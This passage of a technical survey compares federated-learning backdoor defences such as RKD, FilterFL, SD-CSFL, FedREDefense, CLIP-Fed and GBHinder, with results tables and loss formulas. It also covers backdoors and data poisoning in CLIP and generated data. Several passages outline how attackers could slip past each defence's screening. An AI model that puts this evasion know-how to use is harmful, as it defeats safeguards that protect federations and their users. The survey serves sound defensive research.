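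The larger minimum may help the server flag the malicious clients in those first four rounds. Once excluded, their models would drift away from the shared one, and they might never score well enough to return. The shared model would also get through its most vulnerable rounds without a backdoor. In that case, the protection would come more from early exclusion than from adjusting the cluster size during training, and an attacker could try to get round it by behaving honestly for the first four rounds. Alternatively, the experiments may have used a different schedule from the published formula. A record of which clients the server flagged in each round would help show which explanation is right.

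The same test included a large fixed minimum cluster size, which the thesis gives as 20. Alharbi and colleagues write that large clusters excluded many honest models, which reduced attack success but gradually harmed accuracy. In the thesis, Alharbi writes instead that the setting let many malicious models into the benign cluster and raised attack success. The thesis account fits the numbers better, because with 18 honest clients and 12 malicious ones, any cluster of 20 must include at least two malicious clients.

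### Tests against five attacks

The experiments used 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. Each malicious client put triggers into half of its data. Alharbi and colleagues repeated every experiment five times, redividing the data each time. Besides CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

| Attack | How it works | Datasets | α |
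|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | Keeps adjusting the trigger to suit the current shared model | CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 |
| F3BA | Flips the signs of a small number of carefully chosen parameters | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.5 |
| DBA | Splits the trigger into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.9 |
| ADBA | Optimises the trigger so that the backdoor survives distillation | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 |
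| TSBA | Trains in the backdoor, then rescales the update to a normal size | CIFAR-10, EMNIST | 0.5 |

They also ran F3BA on Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, with 60% of clients malicious.

These splits are far more uneven than those in the DROP experiments, which went no lower than α = 1. With ten equally common classes, two random images from the same client show the same class about 10% of the time on IID data. This rises to 33% at α = 0.3 and 55% at α = 0.1.

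Alharbi and colleagues summarise the results as accuracy above 80% with attack success below 17%. RKD did better overall than the other defences they tested, which included FLAME, FoolsGold, FedDF, FedBE and FedRAD. At α = 0.1, some of these defences also had low attack success, but only because their models had stopped learning anything useful.

An attack success rate just under 17% would still be a serious weakness in many applications. DROP kept the rate at or below 5.5% across ten training configurations on IID CIFAR-10, though the two papers used different attacks and data. Alharbi more cautiously describes RKD as stable with up to 50% of clients malicious, although the thesis also includes the tests at 60%. Alharbi also warns that very uneven data can reduce accuracy and cause the clustering to flag more honest clients, and that $Q$ and the threshold $\epsilon$ need careful tuning.

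RKD's success against TSBA is some evidence that attackers cannot hide by controlling the size of their updates. But TSBA's clients try to look normal, not to come closer to the shared model than anyone else, so an attack that aims for the highest score might still succeed.

### Screening for security, distillation for accuracy

Alharbi and colleagues also removed parts of RKD to find out what each contributes. They ran these tests against DBA with 20% and 40% of clients malicious, and against F3BA with 60%.

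| Version | 20% malicious (DBA) | 40% malicious (DBA) | 60% malicious (F3BA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | Works reasonably well | Protection drops sharply | Fails badly |
| Clustering and distillation | Works well | Noticeably weaker | Higher attack success and lower accuracy than full RKD |
| Clustering and median selection, without distillation | Low attack success, accuracy about 20 points lower | The same | The same |

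The attack and the share of malicious clients change together, so the last column does not show which causes the extra damage. The bottom row still shows fairly clearly that screening keeps the backdoor out without distillation, and that distillation recovers the accuracy.

Without distillation, RKD takes a plain average of models trained on non-IID data, which is the problem FedDF was meant to solve. Distillation trains the student on the teachers' combined predictions for real images from the clients' task, so it adds new data as well as a better way to merge models.

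Distillation alone is close to FedDF, so its failure at high malicious shares is no surprise.

In DROP, the roles are the other way round.

| | RKD | DROP |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images per malicious CIFAR-10 client | About 700 | About a dozen at the lowest rate |
| Client data | Non-IID | IID |
| Student's starting point | Average of the selected models | Probably random weights |
| Teaching images | Real | Artificial |
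| Effect of distillation on attack success | Already low without it | Falls from 91.3% to 1.3% |
| Effect of distillation on accuracy | Rises by about 20 points | Falls from 87.5% to 76.1% |

The figures for DROP's distillation come from CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious and a data poisoning rate of 1.25%.

The number of poisoned images explains most of the difference in security. In the RKD tests, about half of each malicious client's batch carries the trigger, so the client's model is likely to stand out. At DROP's lowest rate, the average batch contains fewer than one such image. When Syros and colleagues raised the rate to 5%, DROP's screening was also enough to stop the plain patch attack on CIFAR-10 without distillation.

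RKD and DROP differ in accuracy for other reasons. On IID data, the average of DROP's remaining models was already accurate, so distillation had no lost accuracy to restore. RKD's student also has an easier task than DROP's because it keeps the averaged model's weights and refines them on real images.

Alharbi and colleagues did not test RKD against attackers who poison only about 1% of their data. These attackers' models would move about as far from the shared model as honest clients' models do, so RKD would detect them from their scores only by chance. Their models would also be close to the median, so the second screening would keep them as teachers. The student would then probably learn the backdoor from the teachers' average, as in FedDF.

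## FilterFL, SD-CSFL and FedREDefense: judging each update against extracted knowledge

DROP and RKD replace the average of the clients' models with a distilled model. FilterFL, SD-CSFL and FedREDefense keep the average, and use the knowledge they extract from the models only to decide which clients contribute to it. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean images, so the server needs other evidence to detect it.

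*FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates images of what the shared model has just learned, which may reveal the trigger. *SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues) measures how uncertain each client's model is about a set of artificial pictures. *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) checks whether ordinary training could have produced the update. *GShield* (Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because it uses neither distillation nor artificial images. Its server learns what honest gradients look like during opening rounds that are assumed to be free of attackers.

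| Defence | What the server extracts | When it rejects a client | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FilterFL | Images of what the latest round added to the shared model | The client's model confidently assigns such an image to its target class | A clean shared model from the previous round |
| SD-CSFL | The average uncertainty of each client's predictions | The score is below the 30th or above the 70th percentile for the round | Thousands of artificial images |
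| FedREDefense | Ten artificial examples per client that imitate its training | Training on them fails to reproduce the update (error above 0.6) | Each client's separate update, but no images |
| GShield | The mean and spread of similarity among honest gradients | The client's similarity is too far from the mean | 5 to 15 opening rounds without attackers |

### FilterFL: generating the trigger

FilterFL relies on the observations that a model learns a trigger faster than it learns ordinary classes and that a trigger affects predictions more strongly than ordinary features do. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) illustrated both on MNIST in *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*, the first version of the FilterFL paper. They trained an existing digit classifier for one more round, separately on clean data and on data with a backdoor that turned digits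 into 2s. They then generated images that the original model could not classify but the retrained one could. The image for class 2 from the poisoned model contained the trigger. Laying it over images of other digits made the poisoned model classify them all as 2s, but laying an ordinary image of a 2 over them did not.

In each round, the server first averages all the client models, including any malicious ones. It compares this provisional average with the shared model it sent out at the start of the round. A generator produces one image $x_c$ for each class $c$ and trains to minimise

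$$\mathcal{L}_1=\gamma\,\operatorname{std}\big(p_{\text{old}}(x_c)\big)+(1-\gamma)\big(1-p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x_c)\big),$$

summed over the classes. Here $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities from the old model and the provisional average, and $\gamma$ balances the two terms. The first term is the standard deviation of the old model's probabilities across classes, which is zero when the old model has no idea what the image is. The second is small when the provisional average confidently assigns the image to class $c$. The generator therefore moves towards images that only the newer model recognises.

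These images also contain ordinary features that the model happened to learn in the same round. A second generator separates out the trigger by producing, for each class, an image $t_c$ that the server adds to the first-stage images of the other classes and subtracts from $x_c$. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_2=\gamma\,S_{\text{old}}+\lambda\,\operatorname*{mean}_{k\neq c}\big(1-p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x_k+t_c)\big)+(1-\gamma-\lambda)\,p_{\text{new}}(c\mid x_c-t_c),$$

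where $S_{\text{old}}$ is the average of the same standard deviation over the combined images, and $\lambda$ is another weight. A good $t_c$ turns images of every other class into $c$ when added, and makes $x_c$ stop looking like $c$ when removed. This describes a patch trigger well. It describes a trigger that warps the whole picture less well, because no single image has the effect of a warp when added to others.

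Finally, the server runs every client model on each $t_c$. It rejects any model that assigns the image to class $c$ with a confidence above a threshold $\rho$, and averages the rest.

FilterFL uses the old shared model as its benign reference. The generator searches for knowledge that this model lacks, so the extracted images show suspect behaviour rather than the behaviour of an honest majority. FilterFL relies on the generator's tendency to find the trigger. That tendency is a danger in DROP, where a student trains on the generated images, but FilterFL trains no model on its images. FilterFL also avoids the problem that made FedRAD fail, because the server has inputs on which honest and backdoored models should disagree.

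In the tests, ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients in each round. The results for CIFAR-10 are below.

| Client data | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FilterFL | Same measure, no attack | Accuracy, FilterFL | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 91.73% | 2.33% | 2.31% | 86.66% | 86.53% |
| α = 1 | 88.92% | 2.27% | 2.06% | 86.70% | 86.59% |
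| α = 0.5 | 92.80% | 2.48% | 2.51% | 85.46% | 85.52% |
| α = 0.1 | 97.04% | 7.42% | 6.50% | 72.63% | 74.17% |

The backdoor has essentially disappeared, since an unattacked model misclassifies triggered images about as often. At α = 0.1, FLAME and Multi-Krum both let the attack succeed more than 97% of the time. FilterFL holds up on uneven data because the server doesn't compare clients with each other. With these numbers, about a third of rounds would include no malicious client, and the high accuracy suggests that the server rejected few honest models in those rounds.

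Yang and colleagues also left out the second generator and tested client models directly on the first-stage images. They used GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs.

| Client data | Accuracy, full FilterFL | Accuracy, one generator | Attack success, full FilterFL | Attack success, one generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 96.36% | 85.51% | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| α = 1 | 95.57% | 71.2% | 0.14% | 1.32% |
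| α = 0.5 | 95.45% | 94.68% | 0.14% | 41.61% |
| α = 0.1 | 96.04% | 93.31% | 0.48% | 89.69% |

With one generator, the server rejects honest clients on IID data and at α = 1 because they have learned something new about traffic signs, and accuracy falls by up to 24 points. On more uneven data, accuracy recovers, but the backdoor also returns because the server accepts malicious models. It probably accepts them because the image for the target class shows ordinary features instead of the trigger.

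### FilterFL with 80% malicious clients

The 2023 paper's claim that FilterFL works when 80% of clients are malicious is based on a test on MNIST at α = 0.5. Attack success was 0.85%, compared with 100% without a defence. All seven older methods that Yang and colleagues tested failed when only 50% of clients were malicious, with attack success above 95%.

This result is possible because FilterFL tests each model separately, so it doesn't need the honest majority that a defence looking for outliers does. Having many attackers even makes the trigger easier to generate, because their models dominate the provisional average from which the server extracts it.

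As the share of malicious clients grows, the model has less honest data to learn from. Accuracy fell from 98.55% with 10% malicious clients to 94.96% with 50% and 93.82% with 80%. When 80 of 100 clients are malicious, a round of ten clients includes two honest ones on average, and about 9.5% of rounds include none, so even a perfect filter would leave no updates to average. A model can learn MNIST from a fraction of the data, so accuracy would probably suffer more on a harder task such as classifying photographs.

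The attackers in the MNIST tests were also conspicuous, since a malicious client could train for ten passes over its data while an honest one trained for one. FilterFL is more vulnerable to a few clients that each add a little of the backdoor. If one model in ten carries a weak backdoor, averaging dilutes it further, and the provisional average may not respond to the trigger strongly enough for the generator to find it. The malicious model then enters the real average, and the next round starts from a shared model that already responds slightly to the trigger.

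Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the old model is clean. If it already recognises the trigger, the first term of the loss works against the defence, because the old model's probabilities on a triggered image are uneven and the generator learns to avoid such images. DROP's clustering and RKD's scores also fail to detect a backdoor once the shared model has learned it, but FilterFL's loss actively pushes the generator away from it. A slow enough attack might never produce a round in which the trigger looks new. The obvious test would use low data poisoning rates, with malicious clients otherwise training exactly as instructed.

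### SD-CSFL: a score for uncertainty

SD-CSFL, which appeared at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026, uses artificial images to measure how sure a client's model is of its predictions. For each image, the server computes the entropy of the model's class probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

and averages it over the whole set. With three classes, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.11, while 70%, 20% and 10% give 0.80. The maximum is 1.10, when all three are equal. The score ignores the correct answer, so a model that is 98% sure of the wrong class also gets 0.11.

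The images come from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The prompts ask for pictures of each class in a painted style with bold brushstrokes, so that the classes stay recognisable but the images differ from anything the clients hold. The server has 14,523 of these images for CIFAR-10. It samples rare classes more often so that each class has about the same influence on the score. This balancing improved both accuracy and attack success in tests at α = 0.9. Real CIFAR-10 images worked slightly better than the paintings, but a server that has to avoid using private data may not have any.

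Alharbi and colleagues argue that a backdoored model is less certain about clean images, because it has had to learn two conflicting tasks. The server does not decide in advance how much uncertainty is normal. It sorts the scores of all the clients in the round and accepts those between two percentiles, set by a number $\delta$:

$$p_{\text{low}}=\frac{\delta}{2},\qquad p_{\text{high}}=1-\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

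In the main experiments $\delta=0.60$, so the server keeps the middle 40% of clients and rejects 30% at each end.

Take a round with six honest clients and four malicious ones:

| Client | Score | With $\delta=0.60$ | With $\delta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 0.21 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Honest 2 | 0.28 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Honest 3 | 0.30 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Honest 4 | 0.33 | Accepted | Accepted |
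| Malicious 1 | 0.34 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Honest 5 | 0.35 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Honest 6 | 0.46 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Malicious 2 | 0.48 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Malicious 3 | 0.52 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Malicious 4 | 0.60 | Rejected | Rejected |

With $\delta=0.60$, the thresholds are about 0.32 and 0.47. The server rejects three of the six honest clients, a false-positive rate of 50%, and accepts one of the four malicious clients, a false-negative rate of 25%. Setting $\delta=0.25$ widens the band, so the server rejects only two honest clients but accepts two malicious ones. No upper threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because malicious client 1 scores lower than two honest clients.

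In this example, the lower threshold removes only honest clients whose models are unusually confident. SD-CSFL includes it to catch other attackers, who distort their updates to ruin accuracy and can push the score in either direction. Against backdoors that raise uncertainty, a single upper threshold of 0.47 would catch the same three attackers without rejecting any honest clients.

### What the percentile band can catch

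The number of clients SD-CSFL rejects depends only on $\delta$, whether or not anyone is attacking. With 30 clients, as in the experiments, the server keeps 12 and rejects nine at each end. Suppose every backdoored model scores higher than every honest one, which should be the easiest case for a detector.

| Malicious clients | Honest clients kept | Malicious clients kept | Malicious share of the average |
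|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (20%) | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 12 (40%) | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| 18 (60%) | 3 | 9 | 75% |

At 60%, the middle of the ranking is itself malicious, and filtering makes the average worse than it was.

The reported results are much better than this. Alharbi and colleagues tested SD-CSFL against A3FL and F3BA, two of the attacks used against RKD, and CerP, which implants a backdoor through small changes to the parameters. Malicious clients poisoned half of their data. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.9, SD-CSFL kept attack success low for all three attacks, even with 60% of clients malicious. It also did well against A3FL and F3BA on a harder dataset of photographs of 525 bird species. Each result is the mean of five runs.

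Their detection figures are difficult to reconcile with the published rule. With 40% of clients malicious and $\delta=0.60$, they report catching every attacker while wrongly rejecting 17% of honest clients at α = 0.9 and 20% at α = 0.5. But the server has to reject 60% of all clients. If that includes every attacker, the remaining 20% must be honest clients, which is a third of all the honest ones. At most 30% of clients can exceed the upper threshold, so some attackers must also have had unusually low scores, although the paper describes backdoor scores as high. With $\delta=0.25$, the reported figures include a 75% detection rate. Those attackers alone would make up 30% of all clients, but the band rejects only about 25%. The experiments may have taken the thresholds from some other set of scores, which would also help to explain the good results at 60%.

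Alharbi and colleagues support the rule with conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. They state that the server will reject an honest client with probability at most $\delta$. At the chosen setting, this limit would allow the server to reject 60% of honest clients. The limit does not hold in general, because malicious clients' scores also affect the thresholds. If 12 of 30 clients were malicious and all scored close to the median, they could fill the band by themselves, and the server would reject all 18 honest clients.

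An attacker could try to bring this about by training a model honestly on its own data, measuring that model's uncertainty on similar artificial images, and then training the backdoored model to match. The estimate would be easier if the server reused the published CIFAR-10 and bird images. Alharbi's threat model for SD-CSFL assumes that attackers act independently, so the experiments do not cover a group that aims for the middle together.

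An attacker who poisons only a little data might not need any such effort, because a dozen triggered images among a thousand would create much less conflict between the two tasks than the data in these tests, half of which was poisoned.

### FedREDefense: reconstructing an update from ten images

FedREDefense also relies on distillation, but it distils a dataset rather than training a student model to match its teachers' outputs. The server starts with the parameters that training should produce and adjusts a small set of artificial images and labels until training on them produces those parameters. The resulting set has nearly the same effect on a model as a client's full dataset.

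Xie and colleagues start from the idea that an update from real training should be easy to imitate in this way, while one that an attacker has constructed by hand should not. For each client, the server begins with ten images of random noise and ten blank labels. It takes the shared model $w_t$, trains it on them for five steps, and compares the resulting change with the client's actual update $g$:

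$$e=\frac{\lVert(\hat w-w_t)-g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat w$ is the model after the five steps. The server then alters the images, the labels and the learning rate to reduce $e$, and repeats the process. It stops as soon as the error falls below the threshold, because it does not need a perfect reconstruction. It also keeps each client's ten examples for later rounds, where they need only a little further adjustment.

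An error of 0 means the ten examples reproduce the update exactly, and an error of 1 means they do no better than leaving the shared model unchanged. Honest updates usually gave errors between 0 and 0.3 and malicious ones between 0.7 and 1, so Xie and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6. The server permanently expels any client whose error exceeds it.

An attacker who enlarges an update can get caught because the enlargement can increase the error given by the formula. Suppose the ten examples can reproduce an update of normal size perfectly, but nothing larger. If the client has multiplied its update by ten, the error is $(10-1)^2/10^2$, or 0.81.

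Xie and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using 100 clients, 28 of them malicious, with very uneven data (α = 0.1). Five attacks aimed to ruin accuracy, and two were backdoor attacks: DBA and a scaling attack in which clients enlarge their poisoned updates. FedREDefense identified every malicious client the first time it took part and never expelled an honest one. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the scaling attack's success rate from 92.08% under federated averaging to 4.03%, and DBA's from 79.90% to 3.81%. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the 61.69% that FedREDefense achieved without an attack.

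Detection on CIFAR-10 remained perfect with 72 malicious clients out of 100, and at α = 0.05. As with FilterFL, the number of attackers makes little difference because the server checks each client separately. FedREDefense does not need a clean shared model either, since it examines only how the client got from that model to the one it returned.

But a client that trains normally on poisoned data passes the test, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. Its update comes from real training, so the server can imitate it with ten examples as easily as it can an honest client's update. The DBA clients were probably caught because they had also manipulated their updates.

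Xie and colleagues tested how much damage such clients could do by relabelling one class as another. On CIFAR-10, the model then misclassified 18.40% of images from the chosen class as the attacker wanted. When attackers also enlarged these updates as far as they could without detection, by a factor of one to two, the success rate fell to 10.40% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 17.96% to 30.87% on CINIC-10. They conclude that a federation can more or less tolerate these attacks getting through.

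That conclusion does not apply to backdoors. When malicious clients relabel a whole class, honest clients counteract them by training the model on the same images with the correct label. Honest clients have no images with the trigger, so their data does not directly contradict the backdoor. The malicious clients in the DROP experiments planted backdoors just by poisoning their data, and FedREDefense would have no basis for rejecting them.

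### GShield: a profile from the first rounds

GShield, from December 2025, uses neither generated images nor distilled examples. During its first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server assumes there are no attackers. It measures the cosine similarity of the clients' last-layer gradients, splits the clients into two groups with k-means clustering, and treats the larger, denser group as typical. Over these rounds it records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarity scores.

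From then on, the server computes a similarity score $s_i$ for each client and accepts the client if

$$\frac{|s_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z_\alpha .$$

The $\alpha$ in the threshold $z_\alpha$ is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter. If honest scores follow a normal distribution with this mean and spread, a threshold of 2 rejects about 5% of honest clients and a threshold of 1 rejects about 32%. These rates do not depend on the number of attackers, whereas SD-CSFL's thresholds change with the scores of the participating clients in each round.

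However, the clustering may make the profile too narrow. If honest scores were normally distributed along a single line, K-means would split them near the middle, and the server would estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from one half. A threshold of 2 would then reject about 36% of honest clients instead of 5%. GShield clusters on the similarities between all pairs of clients, so the effect may be smaller, but the measured spread will generally be too low if outliers are removed first.

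Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested GShield against clients that relabelled one class as another. Between 5% and 25% of the 50 clients were malicious, the data was split at α = 0.5, and the attackers were added only after the safe rounds had ended. On CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network-traffic records, with five safe rounds and 25% of clients malicious, the model under GShield still recognised 76.8% of the targeted class. It recognised less than 0.3% under Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. The advantage was smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the model recognised 92.3% under GShield and 88.8% under the best of the other defences.

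The safe rounds give GShield the clean starting point that RKD lacks, but only because the experiments guarantee that the first participants are honest. A real server would have to know this, for instance because it had recruited them itself. The profile also stays fixed after those rounds, while honest gradients change as the model learns. Early on, most clients push the model in similar directions because it has learned little. Later their remaining errors differ more, and a profile from the first five rounds could start to exclude honest clients. Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave a continually updated profile and tests against backdoors to future work. Success against relabelling is weak evidence that GShield would detect a backdoor planted with a dozen images that have a patch in the corner, because relabelling a class changes a client's last-layer gradients for many ordinary images.

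## CLIP-Fed and GBHinder: taking the reference from a source other than the current clients

Most of the defences so far build their reference from the clients' own models. DROP distils from the clients that pass its screening, and FilterFL relies on the shared model from earlier rounds. If most of the current clients are dishonest, their consensus can reflect the attack. In the ten-client example, if six models carried the backdoor instead of two, the average logits for a plane with the patch would be (2.4, 5.2, 0), and a student that matched them would learn to answer "horse". Distilling only on clean images would avoid this, but the attackers' parameters would still dominate any average that the student started from.

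CLIP-Fed and GBHinder use references that the current clients did not produce. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes CLIP-Fed, which corrects the shared model with CLIP, a public model trained on web images and captions. *Fend for Yourself!* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes GBHinder, in which each honest client corrects the shared model with its own earlier model.

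### CLIP as the teacher

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into vectors in the same space. Training moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify pictures it was never trained to classify, by checking whether a picture's vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of a plane" or "a photo of a horse". *CLIP-Guided Federated Learning on Heterogeneity and Long-Tailed Data* had already used CLIP to supervise federated training on uneven data, though not as a defence.

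In each round of CLIP-Fed, the server compresses the clients' parameters and clusters them with HDBSCAN, which RKD also uses. It averages the models in the main cluster, then trains this average on the server's own images with CLIP as the teacher. Gai and colleagues assume that most clients are honest, so they set the minimum cluster size to half the clients. The filter therefore still depends on the clients' consensus. If most clients were malicious, any cluster that large would include some of them, and distillation from CLIP would have to repair a heavily poisoned average.

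The server makes its teaching images without any client data. A multimodal language model expands the class names into short scene descriptions, such as a small plane under a cloudy sky, which guide the image generation. To imitate unknown triggers, the server also adds random noise to the clean images and keeps their correct labels. It adds the noise only in the frequency band that a visible patch changes most. It finds this band by pasting the patch onto a clean image and comparing the spectra of the two versions, which separate coarse patterns from fine ones. This teaches the shared model to ignore disturbances like those a patch causes, but probably prepares it less well for triggers such as a warped image or a purple car.

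### Correcting features and predictions

The training has two stages. The first corrects the feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a vector before the final layer assigns a class. For image $i$ of class $c$, let $v_i$ be the shared model's feature vector, $e^I_c$ CLIP's image vector for the class and $e^T_c$ CLIP's text vector for it. Let $g_k$ be the shared model's own prototype, or typical feature vector, for class $k$. The prototype contrastive loss is the sum over all images of

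$$-\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(v_i,e^I_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq c}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(v_i,g_k)/\tau)}\;-\;\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(v_i,e^T_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq c}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(v_i,e^T_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a temperature.

With $\tau=0.1$, if a picture of a plane has similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 to the sentences for plane, horse and ship, the text term is about −4.7. If noise shifts the features so that the similarities become 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, the term rises to about 3.0. Training then moves the features back towards "plane".

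The second stage is ordinary distillation combined with training on the correct labels $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kt}=\mathcal{L}_{ce}(y,p_{\text{global}})+\beta\,D_{KL}(p_{\text{CLIP}}\,\|\,p_{\text{global}}).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the usual classification loss, the $p$'s are the two models' class probabilities, and $\beta$ sets CLIP's influence.

As in FedDF, the student starts from an average that may be poisoned. But CLIP is a different network trained on different data, and its features and probabilities differ from the student's even on clean images. Matching them probably changes the student more throughout the network than matching the client models would.

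### Results on uneven image data

Gai and colleagues simulated 100 clients with different mixes of classes, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10-LT (a version in which some classes are much rarer than others), and CIFAR-100. Besides BadNets and DBA, they tested LayerAttack, which poisons the layers that matter most to the backdoor, and AFA, a variant that flips signs in those layers. The CIFAR-10 results below list accuracy first and attack success second.

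| Attack | No defence | FLAME | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.87% / 96.11% | 70.75% / 3.55% | 81.50% / 2.77% |
| DBA | 78.23% / 91.69% | 72.75% / 4.22% | 81.75% / 1.86% |
| LayerAttack | 79.30% / 14.18% | 72.50% / 2.54% | 76.70% / 0.19% |
| AFA | 77.43% / 18.05% | 73.18% / 4.05% | 80.91% / 1.42% |

FLAME already stopped most of the attacks, so CLIP-Fed's main advantage over it here is accuracy, which was 7.9 points higher on average. On CIFAR-100, FEDCPA, another older defence, was two to five points more accurate than CLIP-Fed and kept attack success below 1.2%.

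CLIP-Fed's advantage over other defences grew as the share of malicious clients rose. On CIFAR-10-LT, the BadNets attack succeeded against CLIP-Fed 4.54% of the time with 20% of clients malicious and 4.93% with 40%. The success rate rose from 5.16% to 10.59% under FLAME, and from 5.52% to 96.54% under FEDCPA. How unevenly the classes were spread across clients also made little difference to CLIP-Fed. At three levels of unevenness on CIFAR-10, attack success stayed between 0.90% and 2.77%, compared with more than 95% without a defence. Gai and colleagues explain that uneven data disrupt the clustering but not the later training, since CLIP's predictions do not depend on how the clients' data are divided.

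CLIP-Fed tests its two training stages by removing one at a time. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets attack succeeded 6.30% of the time without the feature correction and 7.37% without the distillation, compared with 2.62% with both. Across the four attacks, removing either stage lowered accuracy by between 1.7 and 7.2 points. The paper does not test removing the clustering. It also does not test more than 40% malicious clients, so the results don't show whether CLIP could clean the shared model when most clients are malicious, which is where an outside teacher should be most useful.

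The attackers were also conspicuous. Gai and colleagues tested no share of poisoned data below 60%, and at 60% the smallest trigger worked only 11.68% of the time even without a defence. A less conspicuous attack, like the one in the DROP experiments, would probably get past the clustering and leave CLIP as the only defence.

### Does CLIP know the task, and is it clean?

CIFAR-10 is easy for CLIP. The version used in the main tests recognises more than 90% of its images without any training on them, whereas the federated model reached about 82%. A server with such a teacher could use it directly, unless it needed a model small enough to run on a phone. Smaller versions of CLIP worked about as well in CLIP-Fed, but they too can already recognise CIFAR-10 classes such as planes and horses. Federated learning is often used for private, specialised data such as hospital scans. A model trained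 on web pictures is likely to be a poor teacher for such data, and its mistakes would pass to every client.

CLIP's training data come from the web, where anyone can plant examples. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on about 2.3 million captioned pictures. Poisoning 0.01% of these was enough for a patch trigger to work every time. Attackers can plant poisoned pictures cheaply by buying expired domains that the dataset still links to. *ToxicTextCLIP* describes attacks that work through the captions instead.

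A backdoor can also arise by accident. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption in the dataset. They then searched a publicly released model, trained on a larger related dataset, for a pattern that would make it associate an image with this caption. The pattern they found worked on 98.92% of test images. They can remove suspicious examples from a dataset in minutes, but they then have to retrain the model from scratch, which few federated servers could do.

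Adapting CLIP to a specialised task gives attackers another chance to plant a backdoor. In prompt tuning, a developer leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only the text input that represents each class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) argues that earlier detection methods would miss a backdoor planted this way, and proposes a method that examines the tuned model. In CLIP-Fed, the class texts supply half of the contrastive loss, so a server that bought tuned prompts would be trusting whoever made them.

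A backdoor in CLIP would not necessarily reach the shared model, because the teaching images are unlikely to contain its trigger. A compromised image generator is more dangerous. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, studied a server that used generated images to pre-train the shared model and later to distil from the clients. An attacker added one malicious instruction to the request for images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked 92% to 96% of the time, although every client trained on clean data. Defences that look for unusual updates had little to detect, because all the clients had started with the same backdoor. CLIP-Fed has some protection because a clean CLIP would contradict the poisoned labels, but the classification loss would still train the model to learn them.

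### GBHinder: using a client's own past

GBHinder is for federations that train on graphs, such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. A trigger is typically a small pattern of nodes and edges added to a graph. The server averages updates as usual, and each honest client removes what it can of the backdoor during local training. Since nobody inspects individual updates, GBHinder works with secure aggregation.

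Ordinary local training is not enough to remove a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran three attacks for 10 rounds, then trained for 200 rounds with only honest clients. The backdoors largely survived because the honest clients' graphs never contain the trigger.

Each client therefore keeps an anchor, a copy of its own earlier model, and compares the two models' internal activity on its clean graphs. For each layer, it computes an attention map with one number per node. The number is large if the node has many connections and strongly activates the layer's busiest channels. The client then adds two penalties to the classification loss:

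$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{ce}+\lambda_1\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\big\lVert \hat A^{\,l}_{\text{anchor}}-\hat A^{\,l+1}_{\text{current}}\big\rVert_2+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{topo}.$$

$\hat A^{\,l}$ is the attention map of layer $l$, scaled to length 1, and $\mathcal{L}_{topo}$ penalises differences between the features of neighbouring nodes.

The first penalty compares each layer of the anchor with the next layer of the current model. Graph networks pass information between neighbours at every layer, so a trigger's effect can grow with depth, and Zhu and colleagues use the anchor's shallower layers to limit that effect. In one test on NCI1, a set of chemical compounds, this reduced attack success from 87.11% to 6.51%, while comparing layers at the same depth reduced it only to 17.39%. With a gap of three layers, attack success was 47.71% and accuracy fell to 57.56%.

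### How the anchor changes

A fixed anchor would become outdated and keep the client from learning from the others. After each pass over its data, the client therefore mixes some of the current model $w$ into the anchor $h$:

$$h\leftarrow a\,h+(1-a)\,w,\qquad a=a_0\big(1-e^{-\gamma\delta}\big).$$

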